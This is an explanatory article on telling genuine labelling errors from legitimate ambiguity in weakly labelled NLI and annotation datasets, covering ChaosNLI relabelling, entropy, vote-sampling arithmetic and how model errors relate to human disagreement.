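# Label Ambiguity and Genuine Error in Weakly Labelled Training Data

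## Weak labels, gold labels and items with several defensible answers

Weakly labelled training data gets its labels from a cheap and fallible source, often a small language model, because trustworthy labels for all of it would cost too much or because nobody can supply them. Usually, a *weak model* assigns *weak labels* to a large set of *items*, the individual inputs that need labels, such as sentence pairs, texts or chess puzzles. A more capable *strong model* then learns from those labels. There is normally also a small set of items with *gold labels*, the trusted references against which people check everything else.

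The setting in this form goes back to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, who used it as a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on gold labels, had it label new items, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The larger model was usually more accurate than the weak model, but it also picked up some of the weak model's mistakes. Those mistakes are harder to deal with than random noise because the weak model fails on particular kinds of input, and the larger model can learn the pattern. A more recent version, *Trust Functions* (2026) by Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, uses a small labelled set to train a filter that estimates how likely each weak label is to be correct. The strong model then trains only on the labels that score well.

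Both designs depend on comparing weak labels with gold ones. A *mismatch* is a case where the two differ, before anyone has judged which is wrong. For many items, a mismatch is not an error by the weak model.

### Natural language inference and the woman with headphones

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), in which annotators read a premise and a hypothesis and decide whether, if the premise is true, the hypothesis is true (*entailment*), false (*contradiction*) or neither (*neutral*). The two main collections are SNLI and MNLI. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes SNLI, which has 570,152 pairs built on photo captions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes MNLI, which draws on a wider range of genres.

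SNLI's writers saw a photo's caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label, and any label with at least three of the five votes, including the writer's, became the gold label. About 2% of the checked pairs had no such label, so they are marked with a dash and left out of standard evaluations. All five votes agreed on 58% of the checked pairs. The other gold labels rest on three or four votes but look the same in the data as unanimous ones. As Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, a gold label is only a proxy for the truth, which for a given item may be unknown or in dispute.

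In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the original five votes were for entailment and two were for neutral, so the gold label is entailment. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, later gave the same pair to 100 new annotators for their ChaosNLI dataset. Ninety-three chose neutral and seven chose entailment.

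Those counts, as shares, are the item's *label distribution*: 0.93 neutral, 0.07 entailment, 0 contradiction. The *majority label* is the one most annotators choose, and here it flipped from entailment to neutral. The hypothesis writer's vote, which is one of the five in SNLI, may explain the flip. Nie and colleagues list the old votes as entailment, entailment, neutral, neutral, entailment. If that list keeps SNLI's order, with the writer's vote first, the four other readers split evenly and the writer broke the tie. The flip could also be due to chance. If 7% of annotators favour entailment, three or more out of five will pick it only about 3 times in 1,000, but SNLI's development set has 10,000 pairs, and Nie and colleagues selected the ones with 3–2 votes.

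An item on which careful annotators give different labels is a *contested item*. Whether more than one of those labels is defensible depends on the labelling rule. Both sets of instructions ask what is *definitely* true. In the headphones item, the woman could be listening to a podcast or to nothing, so under that rule neutral is right and entailment is hard to defend. If the rule were instead "what would a sensible reader assume?", entailment would be at least arguable. The *acceptable set* is the set of all labels that are defensible for an item under the rule being used, and an *ambiguous item* is a contested item whose acceptable set holds more than one label. Under the stricter rule, the headphones item is contested but not ambiguous.

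### Three explanations of a mismatch

If a weak model labels the headphones pair "contradiction", the label is wrong. Nothing in the premise rules out music, and none of the 100 annotators chose that label. Developers can drop the weak label, correct it or give it less weight in training, and they should count it as an error by the weak model. This mismatch is no reason to review the gold set.

If the weak model answers "neutral", it also disagrees with SNLI's gold label, but here the gold label is wrong and the weak label should stay. Leaving the gold label uncorrected understates the weak model's accuracy. If the strong model also trains on the gold set, the error enters its training data through the most trusted labels.

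Uzunoğlu and colleagues found something close to this in chess. They took the weak model's moves that their filter had scored highly but the dataset marked as incorrect, and used the chess engine Stockfish to compare each with the reference move. Many of the moves marked incorrect were stronger. When they replaced these moves with the reference moves, changing 4.73% of the training labels, student accuracy fell at all four model sizes, for example from 38.0% to 36.2% for an 8-billion-parameter student. The drops are small (0.1 points in one case), and they credit most of their method's gain to its choice of items, but the results still suggest that the gold label is not always the better one.

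The remaining explanation is that the item has several defensible labels. In another SNLI pair, a person glides under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis has the person "falling to safety". The gold label is entailment, again by three votes to two, but the 100 later annotators split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral. If both readings are defensible, a weak label of "neutral" needs no correction, and neither does a gold label of "entailment" taken as one of the two answers. The form of the gold label does need to change, because a *hard label* names only one answer and cannot express the split. It could be replaced with a *soft label*, which gives each answer a probability (here 0.5 and 0.5), or with a list of the acceptable answers. If the split comes from a gap in the labelling rule, it may be better to close the gap and label the item again.

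With three labels to choose from, the weak and the gold label can also both be wrong. In an example from *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the premise says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis says that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, apparently misreading cents as dollars. Another chose contradiction because the text says cents. When they reviewed the item at least a month later, each rejected their own label. That left neutral, which fits because the premise gives no upper limit. Two of the other annotators still thought the argument for contradiction made sense.

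Weber-Genzel and colleagues use examples like this to separate annotation errors from valid disagreement, which look identical in a table of votes. An *annotation error* is a label given for an invalid reason, such as a misreading or a slip of the mouse. *Valid disagreement* occurs when one item receives different labels for valid reasons. The literature calls this human label variation, a term from *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022). Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all be correct.

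Confusing ambiguity and error does harm in both directions. If a team treats the parachute item as a weak-model error and "corrects" it, the strong model learns to be certain about an even split. If the team treats the $5 misreading as a valid point of view, a plain mistake enters the acceptable set. Harvey and colleagues make the same argument about annotation in general. They list error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity as separate problems that can look alike in the labels but need different changes to the annotation process.

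Plain error does not seem to be the main source of disagreement in other tasks either. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) examines labels for how two stretches of text relate. Of 100 items, 31% showed disagreement from inherent ambiguity and 11% from annotation error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compare chatbot answers. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those. Such shares depend on where each analyst draws the line between ambiguity and error, which can't be determined from vote counts alone.

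### Where disagreement comes from

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) read 450 MNLI items with 100 labels each and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories under three classes. An item can fall into several categories. The last column below gives the share of each category's items on which at least 80 of the 100 annotators agreed anyway.

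| Class | Category | What can split annotators | Items | 80+ agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in sentence meaning | Lexical | A word has a loose or incomplete meaning (how many is "many"?) | 124 | 18% |
| | Implicature | The premise suggests something without stating it | 24 | 13% |
| | Presupposition | The hypothesis denies what the premise takes for granted | 12 | 0% |
| | Probabilistic enrichment | The hypothesis is likely but not certain | 165 | 13% |
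| | Imperfection | Typos or fragments obscure the meaning | 22 | 23% |
| Underspecified guidelines | Coreference | Do both sentences concern the same person or event? | 75 | 15% |
| | Temporal reference | At what time should the hypothesis hold? | 12 | 25% |
| | Interrogative hypothesis | The hypothesis is a question, so it is neither true nor false | 15 | 20% |
| Annotator behaviour | Accommodating minimally added content | Annotators overlook a small unsupported addition | 51 | 25% |
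| | High overlap | Shared wording makes the hypothesis look entailed | 8 | 0% |

In one example of uncertainty in meaning, the premise has a speaker call something absurd and Sir James nod. When labelling the claim that Sir James thinks it's absurd, 63 annotators chose entailment, 35 neutral and 2 contradiction. This example falls under probabilistic enrichment, the most common category in the table, and the headphones pair would fit there too.

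Guidelines cause problems when they leave open a choice that the text cannot settle. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event; otherwise, the correct label is neutral. A fixed rule restores a single answer but creates other problems. If annotators never assume a shared event, only sweeping universal claims can contradict each other. If they always assume one, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts a sentence about someone having a sandwich for lunch. SNLI tied both sentences to one photo, which reduces the problem considerably but does not remove it.

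The clearest example of annotator behaviour involves almost no disagreement. The premise says that 58 percent of a company's hospital beds are empty, and the hypothesis repeats this and adds "said the report". The premise mentions no report, so on a strict reading the hypothesis does not follow, yet 97 of 100 annotators chose entailment. If a weak model labelled this item "neutral", that label would be defensible despite the nearly unanimous gold label. Agreement is decent evidence that annotators will give the same answer again, but weaker evidence that they have applied the rule for entailment.

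This third class covers only the habits that annotators share. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey disagreement across language tasks and similarly divide its causes into data, task and annotator factors, but their annotator factors also include identity, personal values and inconsistency. They separate systematic variation from random variation, since a model can learn only the systematic kind.

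Jiang and de Marneffe also distinguish two kinds of disagreement that affect what a soft label means. In the Sir James item, each annotator may hold roughly the same view, that he probably agrees, but they differ over whether "probably" is enough for entailment. The 0.63 can then be read as a degree of belief that one person might hold. In an item with two readings, such as the one about the boats, some annotators may be sure of one label and the rest sure of another, so the share describes the group but not any individual's belief. The distribution looks the same in both cases, but annotators' explanations can help tell them apart. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) show two annotators who both reason that the premise never mentions something, but one picks neutral and the other contradiction because they differ about what the labels mean.

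### How entropy measures a split

*Entropy* turns a label distribution into one number for how evenly it is spread. With *p* as the share of annotators choosing a given label, the formula adds up one term per label:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A label nobody chose adds nothing to the entropy H. For an item with a 100/0 vote, H = −(1 × log₂ 1) = 0. A 60/40 item gives 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.971, and a 50/50 item gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The maximum for three labels is log₂ 3, about 1.585, when each gets a third of the votes. These values are in bits. Software that uses natural logarithms returns 0.693 for the 50/50 item, so readers need to know which base each source used before comparing figures.

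Label splits of 60/40 and 50/50 have nearly the same entropy, although only the first has a majority label. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) therefore reports both entropy and the most common label's lead over the runner-up.

| Votes | Entropy (bits) | Lead of the top label |
|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0 | 100 points |
| 93/7 (headphones, 100 votes) | 0.366 | 86 points |
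| 80/13/7 | 0.909 | 67 points |
| 60/40 | 0.971 | 20 points |
| 50/50 (parachute) | 1.000 | 0 points |
| 49/26/25 | 1.510 | 23 points |

The 80/13/7 row is a real item from Choi's sample. Its entropy is close to that of a 60/40 item, even though 80% of annotators agree, because the other votes are split between two labels instead of going to one. Entropy is also unreliable in small samples. The original 3–2 vote on the headphones pair gives an entropy of 0.971, but the 100 later votes give 0.366.

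The usual statistic for agreement across a whole set of labels, rather than on a single item as with entropy, is *Krippendorff's alpha*. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Jiang and de Marneffe's two annotators, both with graduate training in linguistics, reached 0.69 when they assigned the ten categories. Weber-Genzel and colleagues got 0.35 from four annotators labelling 500 NLI items, and 0.50 after each annotator withdrew the labels they no longer agreed with. The researchers had expected low agreement because all 500 items came from a pool on which the original annotators had disagreed.

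## Measuring how much people disagree on an item

The votes on an item are a sample of how people in general would label it. A 3–2 vote can come from an item that divides readers evenly or from a clear item that two annotators mislabelled. Distinguishing the two cases requires more labels from attentive annotators.

### One answer with noise, or two answers

The simplest explanation for disagreement is that people have roughly the same answer in mind and report it with some error. If so, the average would recover the answer, and nobody would need to keep the individual votes. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on 500 premise–hypothesis pairs, 100 from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MNLI. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, 50 workers rated each pair on a slider from definitely not true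 to definitely true, with the middle for hypotheses that the premise leaves open.

They dropped 14 workers whose ratings correlated poorly with other people's and 37 who had given too few usable ratings. That left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. Some people use the ends of a slider more freely than others, so they also rescaled each worker's ratings within a batch to the same mean and spread.

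For each pair, they then held back ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which is how ratings should look if people share an answer and differ only by noise (a hard item would just have a wider curve). The other was a mixture that could use several bell curves if these seemed to fit the ratings better. They compared how probable each model made the ten held-back ratings, because a mixture can always match the ratings it was fitted to, but a second peak based on a few stray answers won't help predict new ones.

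One curve was enough for most pairs. Where the single-curve and mixture models differed, the mixture usually predicted better, and in 20% of pairs the second curve had more than a fifth of the weight. A third curve rarely had substantial weight. In one pair with two peaks, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

This is good evidence against noise as a general explanation, but the 20% is not a count of ambiguous items. A misreading shared by many people would also produce a second peak that reappears in new ratings. And because a slider has ends, ratings can pile up lopsidedly near one of them, and describing that shape might take two bell curves even if everyone agrees.

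People might disagree because they see isolated sentences and fill in the missing context differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this with new pairs, made by swapping one word in a Wikipedia sentence for a related word. Workers saw the two words alone, the two sentences, or a whole paragraph before the hypothesis. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 with words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with paragraphs. Fatigue from reading longer texts could explain some of the increase, but it should spread the ratings out rather than create a second peak. The mixture's advantage also grew between words and sentences, though not between sentences and paragraphs. They treat the result as exploratory, but a team that hopes to settle its split items by showing annotators more text should try it on a small batch first.

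### How ChaosNLI collected its labels

For ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues kept the usual three labels instead of a slider so they could compare new votes with old ones. They collected 100 labels on each of 4,645 items. They took 1,514 items from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI. In all of these, the gold label had won only three of the five original votes. The other 1,532 were the full development set of αNLI, in which annotators choose which of two events better explains how a short story got from its beginning to its end.

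Careful annotators can get a low score on an agreement statistic like Krippendorff's alpha when items are contested, so the usual practice of treating a low value as a sign of carelessness doesn't work for such items. Suppose that every item in a set divides careful readers 50/50 between the same two labels. Two careful readers will then agree half the time, as often as two people clicking at random, and alpha will be about 0 in both cases. Majority voting doesn't separate error from ambiguity either, because it removes the minority vote whether it was a slip or a sound reading.

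Elazar, Basmov and colleagues (2020) ran into this in *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* with sentences that leave an action unstated, such as "I started a new book". Their annotators had strong track records and had passed a qualifying test with a perfect score. Fleiss' kappa, another chance-corrected measure, was still only 0.24 on 76 sentence pairs, compared with 0.61 to 0.7 in earlier inference datasets. The researchers then labelled some of the pairs themselves and agreed just as little. In one pair, the premise was that a young man "finished his case" and the hypothesis was that he finished *pleading* it, and the three annotators gave three different labels. Someone who pictures a lawyer will choose entailment, and someone who pictures luggage will choose contradiction. Elazar and colleagues think neutral is arguably right, but that people find it hard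 to keep both pictures in mind. So carelessness didn't cause the low agreement and, in their view, neither did the pairs having several valid answers.

Nie and colleagues avoided the problem by testing their annotators on separate items with known answers. They sampled training items, collected 50 labels on each and kept those on which more than 95% of people agreed. A new annotator had to label five easy items correctly, and about 40% of candidates for the SNLI and MNLI work failed. Those who passed practised on 10 to 12 more, with feedback. After that, each item they saw had a 10% chance of being a hidden check. Annotators who fell below 75% accuracy on the checks or got four in a row wrong could not continue. These later stages removed another 14%.

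The annotators who stayed reached about 92% accuracy on the check items. If they make mistakes as often on the real items, around 8 of the 100 labels on a perfectly clear item will be wrong. The 7 entailment votes on the headphones pair are therefore no evidence of a second reading. Check items only show that someone is awake and understands the task, not that they apply the rule well in hard cases. The same three researchers later wrote in *Distributed NLI* (2021) that some labels in these distributions looked unreasonable, and that it was unclear whether the data were clean enough to be an evaluation standard.

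### How often the majority label changed

| Source of items | Items relabelled | New majority differs from old | Changes as a share of the full development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1,514 | 25.0% | 3.8% |
| MNLI | 1,599 | 31.8% | 5.1% |
| αNLI | 1,532 | 10.6% | 10.6% |

The 25% and 32% apply only to items that Nie and colleagues picked for low agreement. About 4% and 5% are better estimates for SNLI and MNLI as a whole, but they are minimums, because they are calculated as if no label would have changed on the items nobody relabelled.

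Some items on which all five original annotators agreed would probably have shown disagreement with more labels. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels each for 100 such SNLI items. Average entropy was 0.31, much lower than the 0.80 of the relabelled SNLI items. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) gives an MNLI example in which the premise says that a museum displays some wax models and the hypothesis says that thousands of people come to see them. All five original annotators chose neutral. When at least ten new annotators labelled the item and explained their choices, 73% of the weight went to neutral and 23% to entailment, which annotators justified by saying that museums generally draw crowds. If 73% of people favour neutral, five random annotators will all choose it about a fifth of the time (0.73⁵ = 0.21).

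### What five votes can show

The chance that a small panel picks the less popular label follows from the binomial distribution. Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, use it to find the fewest labels that keep the risk of a wrong majority below a chosen limit. For an item with two plausible labels, let φ be the share of people who favour the less popular one. With an odd number *n* of independent annotators, that label wins with probability

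P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) φᵏ (1 − φ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* annotators out of *n*. For a 60/40 item and five annotators, it wins by three votes with probability 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² = 0.230, by four with probability 0.077 and by all five with probability 0.010. The total is 0.317, so the panel gets the majority wrong 32% of the time.

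| True split | 5 labels | 25 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 41% | 31% | 13% |
| 60/40 | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| 70/30 | 16% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 80/20 | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

(With 100 labels there can also be a tie, which happens 5% of the time at 55/45 and 1% at 60/40.)

A five-person vote is less likely to pick the more popular label when the vote is known to be 3–2. If *p* is the share of people who favour that label, it wins 3–2 with probability 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² and loses 2–3 with probability 10*p*²(1 − *p*)³. The ratio between these is *p* to 1 − *p*, so the winner of a 3–2 vote is the more popular label with probability *p*, the same as if one person had been asked. Sampling alone would therefore produce ChaosNLI's change rates of 25% and 32%, without any mistakes by the original annotators, if the more popular label averaged 75% and 68% support on those items.

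Five votes are more useful for finding items to review. The next table compares two rules for flagging an item, again assuming two plausible labels. The top row shows a clear item on which annotators choose the wrong label by mistake 8% of the time, the rate on ChaosNLI's check items.

| Share giving the less popular label | Flagged if anyone dissents | Flagged only if the vote is 3–2 |
|---|---|---|
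| 8% (slips only) | 34% | 5% |
| 20% | 67% | 26% |
| 40% | 91% | 58% |
| 50% | 94% | 63% |

ChaosNLI used the stricter rule to select items from SNLI and MNLI. This rule rarely selects clear items for relabelling, but it misses about two in five items with a 60/40 split. Selecting every item with any dissent catches most of the 60/40 items, but it also means relabelling a third of the clear ones.

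Estimating the label distribution takes more labels than finding the majority. The 95% margin of error on a share near 60% is roughly ±21 percentage points with 20 labels and ±10 with 100, so even ChaosNLI's 100 labels per item are too few to distinguish a 55/45 item from an even one. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, drew small samples from ChaosNLI's votes and compared their entropy with that of all 100. The correlation was 0.44 with 3 labels per item, 0.74 with 10 and 0.85 with 20. Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024), in *More Labels or Cases?*, found improvement over a similar range of label counts using a different method. They repeatedly resampled the data and fitted a statistical model that infers one hidden true label per item from the pattern of votes. The boundaries between labels varied a lot across fits with 5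 labels per item and were fairly stable with 25, while going beyond 50 added little. The model's assumption of a single true label is doubtful for items like the parachute one, but the instability at 5 labels is mostly due to the small sample.

### Spending a labelling budget

Given these numbers, it makes sense to collect a few labels on every item, then many more on the items that split. For 10,000 items, five labels each makes 50,000 labels. If 15% come back 3–2, which is about the rate in SNLI's development set, 20 more labels on each of those 1,500 items adds 30,000. If 300 are still close after that, another 80 labels on each, bringing them to 100 new labels per item, adds 24,000. The total is 104,000 labels, compared with a million for 100 labels on every item. Nie and colleagues paid up to 50 cents per ten items, and at that rate the labels would cost about $5,200 instead of $50,000,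 before platform fees.

A random sample of the unflagged items is also worth adding, so that the team can estimate how many contested items the first pass missed. Collecting 20 labels on each of 200 such items adds only 4,000 labels. The final distribution should leave out the first five votes, because the team chose the item for its split vote and including those votes would exaggerate the split. For the headphones pair, adding the original 3–2 vote to 20 typical new labels would put entailment at about 18%, compared with 7% in the 100 fresh labels.

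Other goals call for different numbers of ratings per item, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also notes. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley and colleagues wanted system rankings that would stay the same if someone repeated the study. They found that one rating on each of *n* documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of *n*/2. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), Homan, Korn and colleagues found nearly the opposite, using simulated ratings fitted to real datasets. For many common metrics, even 5 to 10 responses per item were too few to compare two models reliably, and with the total number of ratings fixed, as many as 100 per item could be the better choice. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Riley and colleagues compared only one rating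 with two, and a ranking averages over many items, so errors on single items partly cancel. Homan and colleagues treat the spread of answers to each item as the truth to be matched. Deciding whether one particular weak label is wrong is closer to their problem, since errors on other items can't cancel an error on this one.

Liao and colleagues describe a system that aims only to recover the majority label. It predicts which annotators will disagree with the majority on an image and cancels those assignments. This saves over 35% of repeat labels while keeping more than 99.9% of the majority labels, but it would also remove most of the evidence that people disagree on an item.

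This arithmetic treats annotators as independent draws from one population, which they are not. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyses the VARIERR data and finds that shared item difficulty is not the dominant source of disagreement, and that annotators' stable individual habits and who judges whose labels also matter. Simulations in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) required more raters when they tracked each rater's habits across items. For one metric on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for conversations, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100. Teams should therefore record who gave each label and have many people label each item. Twenty labels from a small group that reads "definitely" strictly are much less informative than twenty from a broad group.

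### Predicting a split from the sentences

If an item's wording showed whether people would disagree on it, the first round of labels would be unnecessary. Choi tested one kind of clue, words such as "no", "few", "most" and "only" that change which inferences a sentence supports. "Some dogs bark" implies that some animals bark, but "No dogs bark" does not imply that no animals bark. Readers who lose track of this might give different labels.

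Choi ran an automatic tagger over the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI, and it flagged 555 hypotheses as containing a trigger word. As a group, these had somewhat higher entropy than the other 2,558. The difference is uncertain because a hand check suggested that about one in nine of the flagged hypotheses contained no real trigger. If those errors fell on the high-entropy items, the true difference could be negligible.

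Sentence structure is nearly useless for predicting how much people will disagree on a single item. The tagger's four sentence classes explained 3.3% to 3.6% of the variance in entropy, and a model with all 20 structural features explained 5%. Given one item from the more contested half and one from the less contested half, a classifier using those features ranked them correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Choi concludes that sentence structure cannot replace collecting several labels per item. The predictions might be somewhat better on ordinary data, since ChaosNLI's items were all fairly contested, which left less variation to explain.

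Richer features do better in other tasks, but not well enough to skip the first pass. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), Zhang and Çöltekin predicted how much people's ratings of offensive and toxic language would vary, with correlations that Choi puts at roughly 0.3 to 0.45. They suggest assigning more annotators to the items with the highest predicted disagreement. But disagreement was harder to predict on items where people took opposite sides, and the models often underestimated it. A team relying only on such predictions would collect too few labels for some of the items that need them most.

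## Whether model errors fall on the items people dispute

The available studies agree that a weak model's mismatches cluster on contested items, but the share that falls on those items ranges from about a tenth to two thirds. Because of this clustering, many mismatches need a second look before anyone counts them as model errors. If they were spread evenly across the dataset, a team could treat most of them as errors.

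### ChaosNLI's 2020 result

The first large test came with ChaosNLI. Nie and colleagues trained nine language models of the time, including BERT and RoBERTa, on the more than 900,000 training pairs of SNLI and MNLI. They then split the 3,113 relabelled pairs into groups of roughly equal size by the entropy of their 100 votes and computed accuracy within each group. Accuracy fell from about 0.9 in the group with the most human agreement to about 0.5 in the group with the least. They found the same pattern on αNLI. Most of the mistakes the models shared were on low-agreement items, and Nie and colleagues questioned whether it was worth trying to improve scores on those items.

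Part of this fall in accuracy would occur with any labeller. If people split 50/50 on an item, the majority label depends on which annotators happened to be sampled, so no labeller can match that label more than half the time on average. On a 55/45 item, an annotator picked at random gives the more popular label 55% of the time. A model that scores 0.5 on such items does about as well as a single person, so its mismatches there are weak evidence about its ability.

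### The gap that old gold labels hid

Another comparison by Nie and colleagues makes it less clear that models had nearly caught up with people and that only the disputed items were left, as the 2020 result could suggest. They sampled 200 items from each of the three sets and collected another 100 labels per item from a separate group of annotators. They then scored this group's majority label as if it were a model's prediction, once against the old gold labels and once against the majority of ChaosNLI's main 100 votes.

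| Items from | Scored against | Fresh human majority | Best model | Human lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Old gold label | 77.5% | 74.9% | 2.6 |
| SNLI | 100-person majority | 94.0% | 78.7% | 15.3 |
| MNLI | Old gold label | 66.0% | 67.4% | −1.4 |
| MNLI | 100-person majority | 86.0% | 63.5% | 22.5 |
| αNLI | Old gold label | 88.5% | 85.3% | 3.2 |
| αNLI | 100-person majority | 97.0% | 84.7% | 12.3 |

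The crowd matched MNLI's old gold labels 66% of the time and the best models 67%, so the models looked as good as people. When both were scored against the majority label from 100 people, the crowd matched 86% of the time and the models 64%. The old labels hid this gap because the majority label had changed on 32% of these MNLI items. Even a perfect predictor of the new majority label would have matched only 68% of the old labels, and both people and models were already close to that limit.

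The best MNLI score also fell by four points when the gold labels improved, perhaps because the models had learned habits of MNLI's original annotators from its training labels. But the SNLI scores went up, so this can't be a general rule.

The human figures come from only 200 items per set, so the 86% has a margin of error of about ±5 points. A majority of 100 people is also a demanding standard, since one person would match it less often. But sampling error can't explain a 22-point lead. The models made real mistakes on contested items, and a team that attributed every mismatch on those items to ambiguity would have missed them.

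Newer models have narrowed the gap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, prompted nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to label 1,000 items from each set. The best scores against the 100-person majorities were 71.8% on MNLI, 84.2% on SNLI and 91.2% on αNLI, still below the fresh crowd's 86%, 94% and 97%. However, the item samples differ, and stronger models have come out since.

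Kohli also tested whether human disagreement explains why models make the same mistakes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli then simulated nine models that had the same error patterns as the real ones at each of three levels of human entropy but otherwise erred independently. A vote among the simulated models would have been right about 94% of the time, while the real vote was right 72% of the time. Shared difficulty, as measured by human entropy, accounted for only 6.8% of that 22-point shortfall, or 13.5% when Kohli used ten levels instead of three.

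So the models share mistakes mostly for reasons other than human disagreement. One is a bias towards the label "contradiction", which made up about half of the wrong answers on the items that all nine models missed, although it is the majority label for only 16.5% of items.

### Political texts that split three coders

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, ran a similar test with newer models and a wider range of texts. They took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent or whether a UN speech treats climate change as a security issue. For each task, 13 language models and the three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled 100 texts under the same written instructions. The researchers did not discuss difficult cases.

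Krippendorff's alpha among the three ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, which is no better than chance. Nakamura and colleagues therefore split the tasks into seven with alpha above 0.4 and seven below.

They held out each coder in turn, checked whether the other two agreed on a text, and measured how often the models matched the held-out coder. In the higher-reliability tasks, the models matched the held-out coder 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% of the time when they disagreed. In the lower-reliability tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

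The 0.66 is the models' agreement with a two-to-one majority. There are only two labels, so when two coders split, the held-out third coder must side with one of them, giving that label two of the three votes.

The 0.89 is too low as an estimate for texts on which all three coders agree. If the vote is two to one and the held-out coder is the dissenter, the other two agree and the text counts as clear. The published counts allow a rough correction. Of the 700 texts in the higher-reliability tasks, 565 were unanimous and 135 were split. Each unanimous text enters the clear group three times and each split text enters it once, for a total of 1,830 comparisons. The models match the dissenter on about 34% of split texts (1 − 0.66), so their agreement on unanimous texts must be about 0.93:

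(1,695 × 0.934 + 135 × 0.34) / 1,830 ≈ 0.89

The same calculation for the lower-reliability tasks, with 440 unanimous and 260 split texts, gives 0.90. The models' agreement with the majority label therefore drops from about 0.93 to 0.66 in one group and from about 0.90 to 0.65 in the other. (This treats the averages as if they were taken over all texts at once, so the second decimal is uncertain.)

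Another person might not have done better than the models on the split texts. Suppose 78% of people favour one label on such a text. That label wins 78% of the two-to-one votes, for the same reason as with 3–2 votes, and a fourth person agrees with the winner with probability 0.78² + 0.22² = 0.66. The models' score is what a fourth person would get if people split about 78 to 22 on these texts. Three votes per text are too few to tell whether they do.

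The models also disagreed more with each other on texts that split the coders. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with *Gini impurity*, the chance that two random draws from the models' labels differ. For two labels it is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models choosing one of them, and it ranges from 0 to 0.5. The average rose from 0.075 on unanimous texts to 0.250 on split ones in the higher-reliability tasks, and from 0.085 to 0.239 in the others. An 11–2 vote among 13 models gives 0.26, so the models usually leaned heavily to one side even on texts that split the coders.

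A weak point of this study is that Nakamura and colleagues reconstructed the written instructions from the published articles with help from a language model, and vague instructions would add to the disagreement. They therefore repeated the test on three more studies whose original, more detailed instructions were available. The models again disagreed more on texts the three coders disagreed on. When Nakamura and colleagues instead used the original annotators' votes to identify disputed texts, the difference was clear in one study and just short of statistical significance in another. The third study had only one original label per text, so it could not be tested this way.

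### Hard questions also divide people

A hard question with one right answer can also make model errors overlap with human disagreement. The overlap alone therefore can't show that the texts or the rules are ambiguous, though Nakamura and colleagues take it as a sign that they are. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. If a weak model also answers 10 cents, its error falls on an item that divides people, even though only one answer is acceptable.

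Real annotation data contain this kind of item. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) reports that accuracy varied most on conceptually demanding health questions, which also showed large differences between respondents with more and less education. Uneven knowledge explains that pattern better than several valid readings would.

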